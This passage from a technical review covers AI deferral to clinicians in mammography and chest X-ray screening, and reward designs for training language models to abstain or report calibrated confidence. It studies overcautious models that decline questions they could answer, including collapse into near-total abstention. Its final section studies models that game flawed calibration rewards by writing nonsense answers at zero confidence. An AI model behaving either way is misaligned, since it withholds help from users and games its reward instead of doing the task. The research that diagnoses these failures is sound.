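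| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Setting CoDoC to reduce false alarms cut them from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women, a drop of about a fifth, though the paper's abstract gives 25%. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Both reductions assume that clinicians would give the same opinions on deferred mammograms as they gave years earlier. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and say that none of it took place in real clinical settings.

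Triage studies use AI to remove normal mammograms from the radiologist's workload. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, cites earlier work in which the software correctly identified from 17% to 91% of normal mammograms, a range too wide for a clinic to use in planning staffing.

### Use in clinics

Studies in working clinics have mostly tested AI assistance, in which people still decide every case. The largest in this report is the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), which included 463,094 women. Clinics found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used the AI and 5.7 when they didn't. The radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. Because the AI supported the usual two readers, PRAIM doesn't show how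 accurate a radiologist would be on cases that software had deferred.

Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used AI as an extra reader in clinical practice. After two people had read a mammogram, the AI could flag it for another review. This found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. However, it gave people more cases to review, whereas deferral is meant to give them fewer.

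A more recent British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), first simulated replacing the second reader with AI on 115,973 old mammograms. In the simulation, this cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. The AI replaced a reader on every mammogram, regardless of its confidence in the case. Researchers then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the AI's threshold.

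AI assistance also helped readers in a controlled experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for breast imaging. With AI, the share of cancers they caught rose from 83% to 86%, and the share of healthy women they cleared rose from 77% to 79%. Reading time stayed about the same. Readers saw the AI's output as they worked, so this isn't evidence for deferral either.

### When the combination beats both

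A person and a model can do better together than alone if each is more reliable than the other on some cases and the system can recognize those cases in advance. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares several arrangements for finding signs of a severe lung condition on chest X-rays. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate and the AI alone 84.7%. When the AI read first and deferred the images it was uncertain about to the physician, accuracy rose to 86.9%, with the AI deciding up to 79% of cases. When the physician read first and deferred to the AI, accuracy was 82.4%, lower than for the AI alone. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, and the study was a simulation.

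Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Deferral improved three of them, clearing between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the healthy people. It didn't significantly improve the two best systems, which were already much better than the radiologists. Even when the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer, it could hardly improve on those two systems. A different confidence threshold wouldn't have helped, because the scores couldn't be used to find enough cases on which the radiologists were better.

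Hemmer and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a joint system can beat both the person and the model when people know about the delegation. But their participants labeled everyday objects, which people do well without training. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians made more errors of one kind after a deferral than without AI. An evaluation based on old records would not have shown that effect.

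A small drop in human accuracy can cancel the benefit of deferring. In the opening example, the radiologist was right on 75% of the 200 deferred images and the model would have been right on 70%, so deferring avoided 10 errors. If the radiologist's accuracy fell by 7 points, as the clinicians' did in Jabbour and colleagues' estimates, deferring the same images would cause 4 more errors than leaving them to the model.

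### Checks before and after launch

A hospital should measure expert accuracy on deferred cases once the system is in use. This requires a reliable diagnosis from another source, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of other readers. The software should also record the answer it would have given, without displaying it. If these hidden answers are right as often as the expert's, deferring those cases isn't reducing errors.

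Showing that radiologists outperform the model on deferred images may take more cases than a short pilot provides. If a radiologist is right on 75% of 200 deferred images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 81%, which is too wide to show an advantage over a model that is right 70% of the time. With 1,000 images, it runs from about 72% to 78%. The hospital should count missed diseases and false alarms separately, since total accuracy can stay the same while one rises and the other falls. It should also compare results from different times of day and from quiet and busy periods.

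The hospital could show the deferral notice on a random half of the deferred cases to learn whether the notice itself affects decisions. The notice helped in the Serengeti experiment and made no difference in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, so a designer can't assume either result.

The hospital must also decide whether to show the model's tentative answer. In the Serengeti experiment, a correct prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If those effects stayed the same, showing predictions would help only if the model was right on more than $8.7/(5.1+8.7)=63\%$ of deferred cases. The model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred, so hiding its predictions was the better choice.

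Seeing the model's tentative answer may affect specialists differently from other people. Sun and colleagues' system for chest X-rays improved only when it could hand cases to a radiologist who saw the AI's output. A hospital could sensibly start by hiding the tentative answer until the expert has recorded a decision, then showing it and allowing a revision. By comparing the first and final decisions, the hospital could learn how often the model's answer corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

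## Rewarding a language model for declining to answer

Developers can train a language model to write "I don't know" the same way they train it to write anything else, by showing it examples or by rewarding it. Both methods can produce a model that abstains on questions it could have answered.

### Training on examples of "I don't know"

The training examples have to match what the particular model knows. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained the model further on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where its own answer had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

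A single attempt is a noisy test of knowledge. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that it will answer wrongly on that attempt and be trained to be unsure about the question. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally produced better confidence rankings, but it marks half the questions as unsure regardless of how much the model knows.

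On three sets of questions with no valid answer, such as questions built on a false premise, LLaMA-7B abstained 95% to 99% of the time after R-Tuning, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests can't measure excess caution, because abstaining is always the right response.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of R-Tuning on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. In some tests they also gave the model retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

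| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 30.6% | 48.1% | 78.7% | 61% |
| The same after R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 36.4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 40.1% | 44.5% | 84.6% | 53% |
| The same after R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 65.3% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 48.8% | 43.5% | 92.3% | 47% |
| The same after R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 81.5% | 41% |

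R-Tuning worked as intended when the models had documents. Without documents, Qwen's coverage fell 42 points while its selective risk barely moved, and Llama's selective risk rose. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions made both models answer everything and get 71% to 76% wrong, probably because it taught them to state facts they didn't know. R-Tuning's abstentions weren't random, since they roughly made up for that damage.

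The model also became more cautious on other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuned model abstained 91.3% of the time, and its correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Here too, the fine-tuning itself caused much of the drop, since the version with ordinary fine-tuning got only 16.3% right.

### Rewarding answers in groups

With a reward, nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model knows. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares a group of the model's answers to the same question, making those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The size of the push depends on the *advantage*,

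$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A separate *KL penalty*, with weight $\beta$, discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward that distinguishes correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, and it sets the error penalty λ to 1. Suppose a group of eight responses has two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers.

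| Response | Three-outcome reward | Advantage | Two-outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

The two-outcome reward discourages abstaining as much as answering incorrectly. With the three-outcome reward, abstaining has a positive advantage here because the model's attempts are mostly wrong. If six of the eight answers were correct and one were wrong, abstaining would have a negative advantage. The three-outcome reward therefore encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones.

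The results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with documents were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Two-outcome reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL produced 37 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions than the two-outcome reward, and 201 fewer wrong ones. Both rewards raised accuracy over the untrained model, probably by teaching it to make better use of the documents. Abstaining doesn't explain TruthRL's gain, since the two-outcome reward raised accuracy further. Without documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while correct ones fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. On GSM8K, the model abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, so it didn't show R-Tuning's excess caution there.

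Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention $r$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 76.0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 24% |

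They concluded that a reward of 0 for declining is best. But their main measure was the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also scores declining as 0. A user for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good might prefer the last row.

### How normalization erases the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation can remove λ from the training signal. Take a group of eight with four wrong answers and four abstentions:

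| Error penalty λ | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −1 | +1 |

A penalty nine times as large has no effect, because the standard deviation is also nine times as large. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in every group with exactly two different rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the answers has the higher reward, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ and $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$, whatever the two rewards are. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero.

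The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes. In the earlier group, with two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, increasing λ from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.89, close to that of a correct answer (1.10). Such groups may explain why TruthRL's coverage changed with the reward for abstaining. But He and colleagues found that they were rare in their own training and became rarer as it continued.

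Che and colleagues analyzed a model that has nearly stopped answering, so that most groups contain no answers and the rest contain only one. In a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of $\sqrt7=2.65$ if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ for a wrong answer. Suppose λ is 9 and the model would be right 70% of the time. The intended reward for answering averages $0.7-9\times0.3=-2.0$, so the model should abstain. But the average advantage is $2.65\times(0.7-0.3)=+1.06$, so training pushes it to answer. The model is now trained to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of the intended 90%.

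When the model answers more often, the penalty regains some effect and pushes it to answer less often. On questions between the two thresholds, the model therefore ends up answering with a probability of roughly one over the group size. Doubling the group size from eight to 16 would change how often the model abstains on these questions, while changing λ would have little effect.

The simplest correction is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the half-and-half group are then ±0.5 when λ is 1 and ±4.5 when λ is 9.

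### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used Dr. GRPO to train a separate model for each value of λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested each model on 2,538 other problems.

| λ in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
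|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 avoided 52 wrong answers per 1,000 problems and lost only nine correct ones. About 14 of the 52 were formatting errors, which counted as wrong. Raising λ from 5 to 10 avoided another 25 wrong answers but lost 190 correct ones, or nearly eight for each error avoided.

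A developer may not need all five models. With an error penalty of 2, the model trained with λ = 1 scores 75.1 points per 100 problems, while the model trained with λ = 2 scores 73.7. The λ = 1 model also does best when the penalty is 5. The most cautious model does best only at a penalty of 10, where it scores 35.4 points and the λ = 1 model scores 25.1. The researchers used the same problems to choose which training step to report, so the results on new problems may be slightly worse.

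Mohamadi and colleagues also used their models for a form of deferral, giving each problem to the most cautious model first and passing it to the next most cautious whenever a model abstained. The full chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91.1% right but used about ten times as many attempts. Without the λ = 0 model, which came last, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

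High penalties can make training unstable even without the division. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 10 was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80, but on only about 10% of them by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

### How training can collapse into silence

Che and colleagues explain why a model can stop answering questions it gets right. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The model should answer the easy half and abstain on the rest. But answering everything loses an average of 1.48 per question, so at first training pushes the model most strongly toward answering less. If the model hasn't learned to tell the two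 kinds of question apart, it becomes less likely to answer either kind.

The model should recover once the hard questions are out of the way, but by then it has almost stopped learning. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the model answers a question, determined by an internal number $v$ through $\pi=1/(1+e^{-v})$, and let $p$ be its chance of being right. The push on $v$ is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big],$$

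where $v_0$ is the value of $v$ before training. The first two terms in the square brackets are the average reward for answering, and the last is the pull of the KL penalty back toward the original model. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ multiplies all of them. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The reward for answering easy questions and the pull toward the original model therefore fade together.

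The KL penalty doesn't stop the model from declining every question either. If the original model answers 88% of questions, never answering adds a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 0.02 points per question with $\beta=0.01$. In the example above, never answering saves about 1.3 points per question.

As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from below zero toward zero. This looks like progress on a training chart, so the collapse is easy to miss.

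Che and colleagues identify three conditions, all of them necessary in the models they analyze:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- Questions share parameters in a way that lets a push on hard questions also affect easy ones. The theory assumes a particular kind of sharing, in which the signal that separates questions has a limited range.
- Abstaining is something the model can choose during training.

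If each question had its own separate parameter, for example, training would approach the correct threshold as the KL penalty became weaker.

The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model's first word had to indicate whether it would answer or abstain, so they could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 other easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

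A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that training on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. The collapse occurred even though the training algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, so correcting that normalization problem doesn't prevent it.

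A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered, with the median probability returning to 1.0 and the mean to 0.65. A developer with a typical training budget might stop training before the recovery.

These experiments used training mixtures designed to meet the first condition, models from one family, and an artificial choice between answering and abstaining at the first word. They did not test models that can abstain in their own words at any point in an answer.

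### Why TruthRL escaped

Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL didn't collapse. First, normalization replaces the penalty with 1, so it can't shift the threshold when λ is already 1. Second, TruthRL's curated or retrieval-based training questions may have been easy enough that a model could earn points by answering all of them. When given documents, the untrained Llama model did get more CRAG questions right than wrong.

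This explanation is incomplete. Without documents, Llama got 47% of the questions it attempted right and Qwen got 39%, both below the 50% threshold. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, answering everything would have lost points, yet neither model stopped answering. The three conditions are necessary for collapse but don't guarantee it. A model that writes freely may also separate easy questions from hard ones in ways the theory leaves out.

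A model can also learn to abstain on every question when λ = 1. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, independently reported this "abstention trap" when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. With 64 questions per training step, the model quickly began to abstain every time. Every answer in a group then had the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With 128 or 256 questions per step, accuracy still dropped early in training, but less severely.

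They trace the trap to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining has a positive advantage in every such group, and these were the most common of the groups that provide any training signal about abstaining. Early training therefore pushes the model much more strongly toward abstaining than toward looking for right answers.

A developer can detect a collapse into declining too often by setting aside questions that the model reliably gets right before training, then tracking how often it still answers them. If it answers fewer of them, forcing it to answer shows whether it has lost the knowledge or still knows the answers but declines to give them.

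### Changing the reward for abstaining

KARL tries to avoid the trap by making the reward depend on whether any answer in the group is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention loses 1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this reward and half use an ordinary two-outcome reward, which doesn't encourage abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

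The results on NaturalQuestions, without documents, were:

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Llama gave 78 more correct answers and 52 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions when trained with KARL instead of TruthRL's reward, so KARL is the better choice for Llama if the error penalty is below 1.5. Qwen gave 144 more correct answers and 191 more wrong ones, so KARL is better for Qwen only if the penalty is below 0.75. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a reliability score that doesn't correspond to any fixed penalty.

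KARL's reward can also favor answering questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct answer. When it does, KARL penalizes abstaining as much as being wrong.

Training can also leave a model stuck answering every question. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-outcome reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention, because the model never abstained and so was never rewarded for it.

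Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep TruthRL's reward but add $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of abstaining after normalization, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. When one attempt in four is right, abstaining gains 0.5, and when all are right, it loses 1. They first tried putting the adjustment into the reward itself, but that changed the group's mean and weakened the encouragement for correct answers on hard questions. The adjusted method had a better abstention score than TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same accuracy. This result comes from a single training run of 20 steps.

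*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining for models that search the web before answering. The reward starts higher on questions the model is less likely to get right. Training then moves it toward −1 if the model abstains far too often and toward 1 if it abstains far too rarely. This should directly counteract a collapse into always or never abstaining. But because the reward keeps changing, it no longer represents a fixed penalty for errors, so the user can't use it to work out the confidence threshold for answering.

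Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and learns to report its confidence, and the user applies a threshold to that confidence afterwards. The next section covers this approach.

### Putting the target in the prompt

All these methods fix the model's caution during training, but a student checking homework and a doctor checking a dose need different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in the question would let one model serve both. RLEC, a training method from He and colleagues, teaches a model to adjust its caution in this way. The prompt states a target accuracy $t$, such as 90%, and the model uses it to decide whether to answer or abstain.

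The basic reward has an error penalty of $t/(1-t)$, which makes $t$ the threshold for answering. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same reward with GRPO, but its models behaved the same whatever the target. He et al. attribute this mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so they removed that step.

But without the division, questions with high targets can dominate training. A 99% target, for example, has an error penalty of 99. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$:

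| Target | Correct and wrong, b = 0 | Correct and wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 and −9 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

Abstaining still earns 0. The multiplication leaves the threshold at $t$ but changes how much each target influences training. RLEC raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1, which gives the model a strong signal about high targets early on and makes training more stable later.

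The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with targets from 0% to 90%. They then tried different versions of the method and compared how often the model abstained at targets of 10%, 50% and 90%:

| Version | Effect of the target during training |
|---|---|
| RLEC | Clearly more abstention at higher targets |
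| Division by the standard deviation restored | Almost none |
| b fixed at 0 | Clear early on, but abstention fluctuated sharply |
| b fixed at 0.5 | Clear only late in training |
| b fixed at 1 | Almost none |

This supports their account of the normalization problem. The case for the schedule is weaker, because all choices of $b$ gave broadly similar scores on the final tests. They chose the schedule mainly because it had the best accuracy when the model had to answer everything.

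Averaged over eight test sets, raising the target from 10% to 90% made the 4-billion-parameter model abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Selective risk fell from about 32% to 19%, still above the 10% maximum that a 90% target implies. The model has learned to follow the target approximately, without the kind of guarantee that a threshold calibrated on labeled cases can give.

The method worked best on mathematics. On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the researchers varied the target accuracy in steps of one percentage point. The model abstained steadily more often as the target rose, even slightly above the targets used in training, and its accuracy on the problems it answered generally met or exceeded the target. At low targets, it withheld many wrong answers and almost no correct ones. Learning to abstain also did little harm to its underlying ability.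 When the larger model had to answer every question in the eight test sets, it got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0% for a model trained with an ordinary two-outcome reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues had less success with a single model. They put the penalty in the prompt and trained on values from 0 to 10, but the abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across their separately trained models. They didn't divide by the standard deviation either, so normalization can't explain this result. Their rewards matched RLEC's with $b$ fixed at 0, the version that separated the targets early but was unstable. RLEC also trained on about four times as many prompts, counting repeats, and used different models and questions. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

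RLEC was much less successful on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger model got 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. Across ten targets from 0% to 90%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points. A model with 8.3% accuracy at every target would fall short by 37.5 points. RLEC gave far fewer wrong answers than such a model because it abstained much more often. But the answers it gave were hardly more reliable, so it had not learned which of these questions it could answer correctly.

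## Training a language model to state its confidence

If a model answers every question and states its confidence, software can withhold answers whose confidence is below the user's threshold. The same model can then serve a student who sets the threshold at 50% and a doctor who sets it at 95%. This works only if the stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the training reward has to be highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly.

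### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model reports a confidence of $q$. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Penalizing the model by the distance between $q$ and $y$ rewards exaggeration. If $p=0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30.

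The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, squares the distance. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

The reported confidence $q$ affects only the second term, which is zero when $q=p$. An honest report of 0.7 now has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a report of 1 still has 0.30. A *proper scoring rule* is any rule under which the honest report has the best expected score. Another example is the logarithmic score, which penalizes the model by $-\ln q$ when it is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong.

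A proper scoring rule is a bad reward by itself. An answer given with an honest 70% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.21, but a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has no penalty, because the stated confidence matches the outcome exactly.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, correct this by adding a point for a right answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

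$$R=y-(q-y)^2 .$$

At a stated confidence of 0.7, a right answer receives a reward of 0.91 and a wrong one receives −0.49. If the model honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right.

He and colleagues proved that the same reward also covers every threshold a user might choose. For a threshold $t$, let a right answer earn $1-t$, a wrong one lose $t$ and an abstention earn 0, which makes $t$ the break-even chance of being right. The software shows the answer only when $q\ge t$, so adding up the scores over all thresholds gives

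$$2\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt=2qy-q^2=y-(q-y)^2 .$$

RLCR is therefore training for the student and the doctor at once, with equal weight on each threshold.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which made many of them hard or impossible to answer from the text. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

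The table uses two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, grouped by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, six other test sets | AUROC, six other test sets |
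|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

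Rewarding a model only for correct answers left its stated confidence uninformative. The model was wrong 37% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) nearly eliminated the calibration error, though the model answered nine fewer questions correctly per 1,000.

The improvement in ranking is less impressive. A model that was right 62% of the time and always reported 62% confidence would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. Ranking the HotpotQA answers by the probability of their words, which requires no special training, worked slightly better than ranking them by RLCR's confidence. A developer who can set the threshold on labeled HotpotQA questions would therefore have little reason to use RLCR. Its clearest advantage is on the six other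 test sets, where its ranking held up while the alternatives' rankings got worse.

On mathematics, RLCR and the second model had the same calibration error (0.10) after training on 15,000 problems, but the second model had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). RLCR caught up when Damani and colleagues showed the model 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before training it, but that version's accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

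Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than from having the model write about its doubts. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking a model trained only on correctness to write the analysis reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR models remained overconfident outside their training subject. Their confidences in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

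### Rewards that favor deliberate errors

RLCR's reward is safe only because of how it balances its two parts. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied what happens when the calibration penalty is larger. They write Brier-$k$ for a reward that multiplies the penalty by $k$, so RLCR's reward is Brier-1. Log-1 uses the logarithmic score instead. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly:

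| Reward | Right, with confidence $c$ | Wrong, with confidence $c$ | Honest effort, on average | Deliberate error with zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-1 | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | +0.09 | 0 |
| Brier-2 | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −0.12 | 0 |
| Log-1 | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −0.31 | 0 |

Under Brier-2, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true confidence earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, where $p$ is its chance of being right. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model scores higher by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence. Under Log-1, the break-even point is 65%.

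Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They require that more confidence never lowers $f$ or raises $g$, that an honest report is always among the best, and that the expected reward for honest reports never falls as the chance of being right rises. They proved that a smooth reward meets all three requirements exactly when

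$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\quad\text{for every } c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0).$$

The equation makes honesty optimal because, at an honest report, the expected gain from slightly more confidence when the model is right balances the expected loss when it is wrong. The last condition removes the incentive for deliberate errors. To verify it, a developer only needs to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. This is enough because the expected reward for honest reports rises at the rate $f(c)-g(c)$, and that gap can only widen as confidence grows. For Brier-$k$, $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, so $k$ can be at most 1. The logarithmic reward fails because $\ln c$ falls without limit near zero. A developer can fix this by keeping confidence above 1/203 and multiplying the logarithms by about 0.19.

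To see whether models exploit the flaw, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on their own modified HotpotQA. It removes two paragraphs at random from each question, which makes the question harder if the model needed them. The table shows accuracy:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
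| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With Brier-2, the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers on easy questions and fewer than half as many on hard ones, which fits the theory. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

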